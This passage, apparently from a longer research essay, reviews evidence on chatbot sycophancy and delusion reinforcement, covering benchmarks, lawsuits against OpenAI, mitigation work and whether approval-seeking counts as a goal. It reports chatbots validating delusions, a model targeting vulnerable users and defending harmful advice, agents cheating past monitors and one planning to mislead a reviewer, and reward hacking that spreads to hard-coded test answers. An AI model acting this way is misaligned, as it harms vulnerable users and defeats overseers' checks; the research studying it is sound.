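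The original chatbots score highest partly because the team picked passages where those chatbots had behaved badly. The other rows suggest that GPT-4-turbo already reinforced delusions, and that the problem grew in GPT-4o and then fell sharply. No single mistake at OpenAI can account for all these results. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released separately from the ChatGPT updates, scored about as high as GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave delusional replies 64.1 percent of the time.

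Sycophancy and delusion reinforcement also changed by different amounts. GPT-5.4 was about as sycophantic as GPT-4-turbo but gave only half as many delusional replies. OpenAI may have taught it to recognize delusions without making it much less likely to praise and affirm people in general. Approval training could contribute to both behaviors, but evidence about one does not establish the cause of the other.

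### Long conversations, memory, role-play and illness

Long conversations may themselves make a chatbot's replies worse. In DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues added up to several hundred earlier messages to a model's conversation history. With 350 extra messages, models failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 percent of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0 percent. After the researchers tried to adjust for the example set by the chatbot's earlier bad replies, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points but had no detectable effect on sycophancy.

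*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same logs to estimate who was influencing whom. The researchers labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then fitted a model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. In the model, the user and the chatbot could each influence the other's later messages as well as their own.

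Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbots. The chatbots' effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and it became larger after about two turns. A model that left out the chatbots' influence on users fitted the logs much worse, which is evidence that the chatbots did more than echo beliefs people would have developed anyway.

However, the largest accumulated influence was the effect of the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. On average, a chatbot's earlier delusional messages added 1.09 to the log-odds that its next message would be delusional, which roughly triples the odds. A 7 percent chance, for example, would rise to about 19 percent.

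This matters for explanations based on approval because a model trained only to predict text would behave in much the same way. If a transcript already contains ten messages from an oracle who says the user has awakened it, the most likely next message is more of the same. Rewarding approval could make the first such message more common, and prediction alone could then produce more of them.

Mehta and colleagues do not claim to have proved cause and effect. Their method shows that one kind of message helps predict another, but something outside the conversation, such as a user's worsening sleep, could affect both. An experiment that deliberately encouraged delusions would give stronger evidence but would be unethical.

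Memory could extend this process from one conversation to the next. DelusionEval did not test memory, which the team mentions as one possible reason GPT-4o behaved better in the test than in the original logs. Some users carried a chatbot's character over by hand. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations and kept revising it.

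Much of this looked like role-play, which makes it harder to tell whether a model is endorsing a belief or continuing a story. Moore and colleagues read the reasoning of a large Qwen model and found that it often justified its replies as fiction or metaphor. In one case it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. The user may not have thought of the conversation as a narrative. A model can make this mistake without being rewarded for approval, because human writing contains many stories about machines that come to life.

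Romantic messages in the logs are similarly hard to interpret. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Romantic interest from either side also predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. A system optimized for engagement might behave this way, but so might a model that only imitates romantic writing. The longer conversations might also occur because people who are already attached to a chatbot probably talk to it for longer.

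Mental illness clearly matters in some cases but does not explain all of them. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his existing delusions. Longreads (2025) summarizes a New York Times report on a Mr. Torres, who had no history of mental illness that might cause breaks with reality. ChatGPT told him that the world "was built to contain you" and that he was waking up.

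DelusionEval uses the same users for every model, but rates of delusional replies ranged from 11 percent for GPT-5.4-mini to 70 percent for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. A user's illness may determine who comes to harm, but it cannot explain why some models endorse the same delusion far more often than others.

In all of these cases, the chatbot wrote replies that people believed or acted on, and none of the cases depended on it using tools or acting on its own. In the chat logs, the chatbots often claimed access or abilities they lacked, so some of their apparent autonomy was fiction. DelusionEval reproduced many of the harmful replies by asking models only for text. The main feature that went beyond a plain chat model was memory, which changes what the model reads but doesn't let it act on the world.

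### How common such conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first large-scale estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress or attachment. In a given week, about 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, though the groups overlap.

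The figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. People have psychotic episodes without chatbots, and OpenAI offered no comparison with similar people who do not use chatbots. Such rare events are also hard to count. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 2,000 ordinary users would by itself produce a rate of 0.05 percent, most of the 0.07 percent OpenAI reported. The company warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

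*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on approval. Anthropic researchers and academic colleagues used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. This most often took the form of sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. Most of these conversations escalated as they went on.

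In a separate set of conversations where users had sent feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-ups more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the more distorting answer higher.

This study provides some of the most direct evidence from real use that users' approval can reward chatbots for reinforcing delusions. It does not show how far Anthropic trained its models on such ratings, and people who send feedback may differ from those who do not.

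The share of feedback conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around that time, but the researchers do not know whether the models caused the increase. A change in who sent feedback, or growing trust in AI, could also explain it.

Most of the measurements concern potential harm, because transcripts seldom show what users did afterward. But in about 50 cases, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs that Claude had validated, and some of them ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements.

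### What plaintiffs allege about engagement

In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine accuse OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and the wrongful death of their son Adam. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement and session length ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025).

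OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 filing, it said that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Rachel Metz reported for Bloomberg.

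As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. A February 3, 2026 order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists at least five suits in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. In April, a federal judge declined to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The ruling addressed whether a related state case should go first, not ChatGPT's role in the deaths, according to Daily Journal (2026). The mother's estate separately alleges that Altman overrode safety objections to rush the product out, according to Fortune (2025).

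Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of deceptively promising safety, especially to parents, while selling a harmful product. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. They raise a separate concern about AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa's suit includes a count about OpenAI's testing of such agents. The claims about sycophancy therefore do not depend on the chatbot being able to act on its own.

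OpenAI generally answers complaints about engagement by saying that return visits are a sign of usefulness. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to them "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement".

OpenAI considered whether users came back daily when it chose a sycophantic version of ChatGPT, but nobody outside the company has shown that it set out to make people dependent. It had some warning that heavy use might be a problem. With researchers at MIT, it surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea languished for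 months. Some employees thought the study was too small and poorly designed. Loneliness might also lead to heavy use, so the finding does not prove that ChatGPT caused the poor outcomes.

Even a verdict against OpenAI might be weak evidence about the effects of reward training, because a jury can find that a company failed to warn users without deciding why its chatbot wrote what it did. The lawsuits could still provide better evidence if they force OpenAI to disclose how it weighted its rewards and what its employees knew about the A/B tests.

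### Reducing sycophancy without giving up reward

After the April failure, OpenAI kept using user feedback but said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy and let behavior problems block a release. By October 2025 it had also trained GPT-5 further with help from more than 170 clinicians, who wrote example answers and rated the chatbot's replies.

In difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, clinicians found 39 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The reduction was 52 percent for suicide and self-harm and 42 percent for emotional reliance. In an automated test on the mental health conversations, the new model scored 92 percent, compared with 27 percent for the version of GPT-5 released in August.

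The automated test is weaker evidence than the clinicians' ratings, because OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to score it. But the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 percent of answers. OpenAI also sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks, so retraining alone does not explain every improvement that users experienced.

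DelusionEval is a more independent check, although its judge was an OpenAI model. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm and violence in 63.2 percent of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0 percent in the original conversations and 13.2 percent for GPT-4-turbo. GPT-5.4 almost never facilitated harm. The test may understate the improvement, because GPT-5.4 had to continue from GPT-4o's messages, which it might never have written itself.

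In the same test, Anthropic's larger Claude models did better than its smaller ones on some behaviors and worse on others. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment to the user or otherwise emphasized the relationship in 27.0 percent of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The test does not cover the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

Anthropic has also tried to automate the repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. For sycophancy, the agents worked on a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. They proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, looked at its scores, and repeated this for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model or seriously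 damage the small model's abilities in math, general knowledge and following instructions.

The best method reduced sycophancy on the tests the agents could see and on one the researchers had hidden from them. It also worked on a larger model, but a good deal of sycophancy remained. In further runs to study the setup, the full system closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model's scores on the visible tests and perfect scores.

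In 98 percent of their methods for reducing sycophancy, the agents had the model produce answers that did not give in to the user, then trained it to imitate those answers. This extends the approach that Wei and colleagues at Google used in 2023. The experiment therefore shows that imitation can reduce sycophancy in a finished model, but not that anyone has designed a reward that avoids the problem.

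Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to commercial practice, in which an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. With about 2,400 training examples, the agent raised the model's score across the ten behaviors to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The score covers deception, power seeking and other failures as well as sycophancy, so a model could score well overall and still do poorly on sycophancy.

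If such repairs last, companies could make their chatbots much less sycophantic without giving up reinforcement learning. The fall in delusional replies between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 already suggests that they can correct much of the behavior without adopting a system like Scientist AI. This would weaken the argument that today's sycophancy proves developers must stop training with rewards.

A lower sycophancy score would not refute Bengio's concern that a more capable model would please people in ways its makers fail to notice. The model may have stopped trying to please people, or it may now please them in ways the test misses. Hidden tests help distinguish these cases, and it is encouraging that the agents' method passed one. But Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company might do next.

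Optimizing against a test also creates an incentive to game it. Monitors caught the agents cheating in 2.4 percent of their attempts across the ten behaviors. One agent considered training a model on examples that resembled the sycophancy test and telling a reviewer that the examples were generic. Human developers with a release deadline could be similarly tempted.

A model with a low sycophancy score can also fail in other ways. Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest rate of sycophancy in DelusionEval, at 9.9 percent, but it discouraged self-harm and violence in only 5.0 percent of the relevant replies. A model's reply never affects the next message in the test, so the results cannot show whether a slightly too agreeable answer would lead a real person further into a delusion over several weeks. An average can also hide how a model treats a small group of vulnerable users, as it did in the experiments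 by Williams and colleagues.

User preferences may not be enough to keep such repairs in place. OpenAI has tested safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. It found no meaningful difference in how much users liked replies in everyday chats with and without the summaries. The summaries did not lower approval in this case, but an A/B test based on approval would not have given OpenAI a reason to add them either.

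Other repairs have been less popular. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users found it cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo attached to his message included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

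## Whether learned approval-seeking counts as a goal

OpenAI's target of 5 percent more daily users was a goal in the ordinary sense, because people chose it and wrote it down. Researchers can only infer whether a chat model has a goal of its own from its training, behavior and internal workings, and these kinds of evidence support different claims.

The weakest claim about approval-seeking is that training selected the model for approval, making the kinds of reply people liked more common. A stronger claim is that the model behaves as if it sought approval, so someone could predict its replies well by assuming it wanted to be liked. The strongest is that the model represents how the user will react and chooses its reply because of that expected reaction. Bengio and colleagues define implicit agency as a kind of behavior, but their fear that a more capable system would steer people in unforeseen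 ways depends on something closer to representation.

Training can select a model for winning approval without the model representing approval. In principle, an enormous table could replace the chat model by listing, for every possible message, the probability of every possible reply. In the idealized case, reward training would change the table as it changes a network, by multiplying each reply's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling. A table that gave replies agreeing with a false belief 30 percent of the time could give them 76 percent of the time after training, as in the earlier example. Training would have selected the table for approval as thoroughly as it selects any chatbot, but nothing in the table would represent a user's reaction.

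A real network is far smaller than such a table and has to generalize to messages that were not in its training data. That might lead it to represent what people like, but we would need separate evidence to show that it does.

### Four tests of a goal

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. They regard the choice of goal as arbitrary, since a system that can hold a goal could have held the opposite one. Approval fits this description, because a developer could reverse the sign of the reward and train a chatbot to seek disapproval.

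It is less clear where to look for the preference. In the example of a classifier that counts one category double, the preference comes from the training objective, and the classifier need not represent what its labels bring about. By that standard, every model trained on approval counts as having the preference, including the table. A stricter test would be to change only which reply will please the user and check whether the model's choice changes to match.

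In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose a statistical sign of intention, which is that a system reliably produces an outcome that undirected behavior would almost never reach. They have in mind harms that require many coordinated errors across many queries or users. A thumbs-up is a poor example because ordinary helpful replies often get one. A better example would be persuading thousands of people to give up their friends for a chatbot.

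They also note that finding a rare outcome requires a search guided by some signal of progress. Approval training supplies that signal, so a model's unusual popularity may only be evidence that the training process searched well.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will change what it charges, whereas a rock that happens to block a pipe will not change size if the pipe gets wider.

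Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat and its designers together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. They likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished model, because its weights no longer change. On this account, a company that keeps retraining a chatbot on fresh thumbs-ups is part of a system that seeks approval, whatever goes on inside the chatbot, because the next version would be more candid if users came to prefer candor.

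A language model might still pass the test on its own, since it can learn about a change from its prompt. But a user who writes "I dislike flattery" is both giving an instruction and indicating what earns approval. In a cleaner test, the prompt would say that a hidden panel scores the model's replies and prefers blunt ones, without asking the model for anything. A text predictor imitating someone eager to please might also adapt, so passing would not show whether the goal came from reward or from human writing.

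MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, put a number on the claim about behavior. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, compares two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes that the system pursues a particular goal, and the other assumes that it picks at random. For a single decision among n options, the formula is

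MEG = the largest value, over all k, of the average of [ln P_k(choice) − ln(1/n)]

Here P_k(choice) is the probability that a goal-seeking system would make the choice the real system made, given what it observed. That probability is proportional to exp(k × expected utility), where utility is a score for how well an outcome fits the goal. The number k describes how consistently the system picks the better option. At k = 0 it chooses at random, and at very large k it almost always picks the best. Trying every k means that a system that often picks worse options can still count as pursuing a goal.

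MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and runs toward it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting k predicts that rate, which gives an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives ln(1/2), or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always ran toward the cheese would get the maximum score of 0.69.

The expression for P_k has the same form as the result of idealized reward training. If the imaginary table began with all replies equally likely, training it on approval would produce the kind of system that MEG scores as pursuing approval. A high score is therefore evidence about how a system behaves, but it doesn't settle whether the system represents approval.

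The score also depends on which outcome researchers choose. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text. The outcome has to be the user's reaction, which is outside the text. Chat logs are not enough to calculate this score, because researchers also need to know how users would have reacted to other replies.

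### A model that always agrees and a model that adapts

Suppose a chatbot can either flatter a user or challenge them. Some users reward flattery and others reward candor, and the chatbot can tell which kind it is talking to. One model flatters everybody. Another flatters the users who reward flattery and challenges those who reward candor. Counting approval as +1 and disapproval as −1, MEG gives them these scores for the goal of winning approval:

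| Users who reward flattery | Model that always flatters | Model that adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 98% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When users are evenly split on whether they like flattery, assuming that the constant flatterer wants approval does not help predict its replies. As more users reward flattery, the same habit looks more like a pursuit of approval, until the two models are indistinguishable. MEG also does not distinguish seeking approval from avoiding it, so if every user hated flattery, the constant flatterer would again score 0.69, this time for reliably displeasing people.

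The 2026 test gives a similar result. If half of 20 users reward candor, replies chosen by coin flip would please all 20 about once in a million attempts. The adaptive model pleases all of them every time, and the constant flatterer pleases ten. If all 20 reward flattery, both models please everyone, even though the constant flatterer has no aim.

The result of the 2025 test depends on whether one looks for the preference in the training objective or in the models' choices. Training on approval could have produced either model, so the objective does not distinguish them. Their choices do, because only the adaptive model picks the response that wins approval when that response is not the flattering one.

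The adaptive model might predict each user's reaction, or it might have learned two habits, such as praising people who write warmly and challenging people who write curtly. The two would behave identically as long as curt writers preferred candor. The test that Kenton and colleagues propose can distinguish them if researchers introduce an exception, for instance by telling the model that a particular curt user loves praise. A model that predicts reactions should switch to flattery, while a model with two fixed habits should keep challenging the user.

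### Targeting and written reasoning

In the study by Williams and colleagues, the model that learned to encourage only a vulnerable minority resembles the adaptive model. Its behavior can't be explained by the simplest habit, agreeing with everyone, but it could still be explained by a set of habits that particular cues set off. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Attackers usually install backdoors, but here ordinary training on feedback created one.

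They also found that harmful behavior learned in one scenario consistently carried over to related scenarios, and often to quite different ones. The model had therefore learned more than a list of memorized cases, but it could still have learned only a general tendency to give certain kinds of people what they seem to want. To test whether the model was tracking approval itself, researchers could describe a user as gullible and dependent but add that this user gives low ratings to encouragement. If the model encouraged the user anyway, it would be responding to the user's gullibility and dependence rather than to the expected rating.

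The model's written reasoning is similarly ambiguous. Williams and colleagues took a model trained on a user population that was 10 percent exploitable and showed it two versions of the same person, only one of which had traits that suggested vulnerability. Its reasoning led to different advice for each. Writing out its reasoning almost never led it to reject the harmful advice, and when asked afterward to justify that advice, it reliably defended it as harmless. When the researchers confronted the model about treating people differently, it tended either to refuse to continue or to admit that it tailored its replies.

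If the reasoning is faithful, it suggests that the model intends to manipulate people rather than doing so out of habit. But the model nearly always gave the user's welfare as its aim, not winning approval. If the reasoning is a rationalization, as Williams and colleagues suspect, it reveals little about any aim. They speculate that the model absorbed the excuses it had learned to give users and began repeating them in its private notes.

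### What researchers have found inside sycophantic models

MacDermott and colleagues point out that studying a network's internals could reveal what it pursues in a way that holds up in new situations, where behavioral measures are weakest. Most such work on sycophancy has traced how a user's opinion affects the model's answer.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They took factual questions that three open models answered correctly until a user suggested a wrong answer. They ran each question with and without the suggestion, copied parts of the model's internal activity from the run without the suggestion into the run with it, and checked whether this restored the right answer.

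In Llama 3.1, the user's opinion began at around layer 12 to influence the position in the text where the model forms its answer. The model retrieved the answer itself only from layer 17 onward. A small set of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, carried the opinion. Switching these heads off removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on questions without a suggestion. In the other two models, more heads carried the opinion.

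Chen and colleagues then varied how the user expressed the opinion. Eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same when the user described the answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. The heads therefore seem to represent the opinion's meaning, not just its wording. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", only four of the top ten stayed the same, and some of the others appeared to suppress the model's original answer.

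Learned approval-seeking looks more like a set of habits than a single drive to please. The path that Chen and colleagues traced from the user's opinion to the model's answer has no visible step at which the model predicts how the user will feel. But they were not looking for such a step, and switching off the opinion heads could not have ruled it out, because even a person who badly wanted to be liked would stop agreeing with opinions they could not hear. A single goal could also use different mechanisms for different kinds of pressure.

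Other researchers look for directions in a network's activity that raise or lower sycophancy when added to it. Results vary a good deal between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares deference on factual questions with deference on matters of opinion. In a Gemma model, the directions for the two were nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.84 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). In Llama 3.1, the direction for opinions changed opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, but the direction for facts changed it by only 19. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no workable direction for giving in under pressure.

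Steering a chatbot's internal activity to make it less sycophantic might also make it less willing to accept what is true. According to *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model's internal activity differs between agreeing with a false claim to suit the user and agreeing with a true one. However, steering along a direction calculated from both kinds of agreement did not affect one more than the other.

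Some evidence suggests that sycophancy is part of a character. Researchers showed in 2025 that they could control it with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that directions for general critical roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, also reduce sycophancy, 68 percent as much as a purpose-built direction in a Gemma model and 98 percent as much in a Qwen model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 open models prompted to have agreeable or disagreeable personalities. Agreeable personalities made several models, including Llama 3.1 8B, markedly more sycophantic, but had little effect or the opposite effect on others.

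A character can have goals, and agreeable people often want others to like them. But none of these studies showed that a model represents approval and acts on it. To show that, researchers would need to find the model's prediction of the user's reaction, change that prediction without changing the user's stated opinion, and see whether the reply changed.

Language models can probably learn a goal of this general kind. To study whether auditors can detect hidden objectives, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model one (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They first taught the model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit them. Because they built the objective in deliberately, their work does not show that ordinary approval training would produce one.

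### Whether sycophancy spreads to other reward-seeking

If training a model to be sycophantic also made it cheat at programming, that would suggest the model had learned something more general than a habit of agreeing with people.

In the Anthropic study *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a Claude model very rarely rewrote its own reward function. The study provides little evidence about where sycophancy alone would lead because, as Williams and colleagues note, it relied on a carefully designed sequence of training tasks.

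Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested the spread more directly by training small open models to exploit a reward model in one area and measuring the effect in others. Training on sycophancy alone raised cheating on programming tasks, such as writing the expected answers directly into the code, from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. Training on programming alone raised sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although the training did not reward it. For comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning aimed at human preferences raised sycophancy to about 72 percent.

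These effects are large, but the training differed from ordinary approval training because Beigi and colleagues also rewarded the model for evading a second network that tried to detect exploitation. A model trained to score highly without getting caught may learn a general tendency to cheat that a model trained only to please people would not. Part of the rise in sycophancy could also have a simpler explanation. The test measured whether the model kept its correct answers when a user disagreed, and heavy training on an unrelated task might have made its answers less stable in general.

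Their detector gives some reason to doubt that the two behaviors are the same. It was meant to distinguish exploitative replies from good ones using the reward model's internal activity. A version trained on sycophancy was fairly good at recognizing needlessly long answers. But the detectors did little better than guessing when applied across programming and either sycophancy or length, scoring 0.55 to 0.62 where 0.5 is chance. These measurements come from the reward model, and the chat model could organize the same behaviors differently.

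Even if later work confirms the spread, it may not be evidence that models have a goal of being liked. Passing a program's tests doesn't require pleasing anyone, so a model that both flatters people and cheats on tests would seem to be pursuing high scores. That would be harder to reconcile with Turner's argument that training does not usually make a system value reward itself. Another possible explanation is that training on one kind of dishonesty makes a model act like a generally dishonest person.

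### Planning for a user's return

If a model gave up some approval now to gain more later, that would be clearer evidence of a goal. For example, it might criticize a user's work to earn trust, or hold back an interesting answer so that the user came back the next day.

No published experiment appears to have shown a chat model planning across sessions to keep a user. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) notes that training on human feedback typically rewards individual replies, not whole conversations, so most training does little to encourage such planning. Williams and colleagues tried to optimize over longer conversations, but training was too unstable for a clear test. In their advice setting, the model's first reply influenced a decision that affected later ratings, but training could reinforce that reply even if the model did not look ahead.

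Training for retention can likewise produce a chatbot that brings people back without planning anything. At Slingshot AI, a separate network predicted whether users would return, and the chatbot only had to learn which replies scored well.

Language models can already predict people's reactions to some extent. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* describes a system in which a language model predicts the emotion a reply will cause, forecasts whether the conversation will succeed, and uses these predictions to improve the chatbot's instructions. The developers asked for those predictions, so the system does not show that a chatbot would make them on its own to win approval.

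MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must be at least as goal-directed toward the nearer one. In their example, anything that aims at next week must also aim at tomorrow. This would make long-term aims easier to search for. If a chatbot could influence next month's use only through how users felt at the end of each conversation, researchers could start by measuring its goal-directedness toward those feelings, and a score of zero would rule out the goal of influencing next month's use. In practice, a chatbot may also influence later use in other ways, such as through a saved memory or an unfinished story, and researchers would have to include those in the measurement.

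### Why the answer matters more for stronger systems

The harm that current chatbots do may not depend on whether they have a goal. Someone who stops taking medication because a chatbot left out the risks of stopping is in the same danger whether the chatbot predicted their gratitude or only repeated a pattern that had earned good ratings. Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Changing the training and the release criteria could therefore prevent much of the harm from today's chatbots, even if nobody finds out what the models represent.

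Predictions about stronger systems are different because they concern situations that training did not cover. If developers blocked a chatbot's usual forms of praise after training, a model with only a habit of praising would probably not replace them, while one that represented approval could start offering sympathy or selectively leaving things out instead.

While training is still running, it is hard to tell whether a model is working around an obstacle itself or training is reinforcing replies that happen to avoid it. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations in which the model lied about bookings, it talked users out of their trips more often. The reward was still in force, so training could have produced this change by reinforcing whichever replies got past the filter. To see whether the model could get around the obstacle on its own, researchers would have to impose it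 after training had ended.

Models may become more likely to represent approval as they improve. A few fixed habits earn nearly all the available reward when a model has only a few kinds of users, but when hundreds of millions of users want different things, the single rule of predicting what will please each person and saying it could replace a vast number of separate habits. A more capable model would also predict more accurately, so it would earn more reward by following the rule. This makes the extrapolation from sycophantic chatbots to approval-seeking agents plausible, but it is still a conjecture. Researchers could test it by training small and large models on the same approval signal, then changing what particular users reward and measuring which models adapt.

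## How Scientist AI is meant to remove the incentive to please

Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt at training that produces neither a desire to be liked nor a habit of agreeing, which would make the difference between them matter less. Its central component is the Predictor, a network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero does not train the Predictor to hold a conversation. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes sycophancy to the assistant role itself, because training a model to please people makes its answers depend on the effects those answers will have.

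### Recording who said what

In the design Bengio and colleagues published in 2026, a preliminary step called contextualization turns every source into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, program outputs, and proven statements count as factual observations. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place.

For example, the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The training data would record only that the society made this claim in its FAQ in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. It would likewise record a greeting as the fact that a particular person said hello.

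This step targets sycophancy learned by imitation. A text predictor treats a friend's praise for a bad poem as an example of how to reply to a poem, whereas the Predictor treats it as evidence that one person praised another's poem, perhaps more out of politeness than because of the poem's quality. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A text predictor would learn to repeat them, but a model trained on attributed records should mainly learn more about the people who make them.

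Attribution alone does not prevent imitation. A network could learn from such records how often friends flatter poets and reproduce the flattery if someone asked what a friend would say. Users therefore need a way to ask whether the poem is good, but the records do not contain that answer.

### Inferring whether a claim is true

The design treats the truth of each recorded claim as a hidden variable. When a record shows that someone asserted X, a second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the assertion. These must include "X is true" and might also include that the speaker was joking or had something to sell. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities according to how well the explanations fit the records.

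Suppose patients in ten countries report that a drug makes them drowsy. A single fact about the drug explains all the reports, whereas an account based only on what people tend to say needs a separate reason for each. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor the single fact because it explains the same reports with fewer assumptions.

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement after taking the evidence into account:

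P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement in question, x is any context given with it, and D_n is the set of n training records. P_0 is the prior, which gives the probabilities before any of those records are taken into account. The training loss, a measure of error, is zero only when the Predictor's answers match this posterior, so a Predictor that raised its estimates to please people would have a higher loss. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues call it honest only in the sense that no aim influences it.

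A harder problem is that the variable labeled "X is true" might come to mean "most people who write about X would accept it". The two meanings give the same answer on most subjects but differ where popular opinion is wrong, which is where an honest answer is most useful. Bengio and colleagues reply that a mistaken meaning would fit badly with measurements, translations, contradictions and logical consequences elsewhere in the data. They present this as an assumption to test.

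The assumption looks safer for chemistry than for personal advice, where there are few measurements to correct what people say. The accuracy argument also applies only to questions that have a true answer, and some may have none. In disputes like those Cheng and colleagues studied, the Predictor could estimate how likely an apology would be to end the quarrel, but there might be no fact about who was right.

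### One message in three systems

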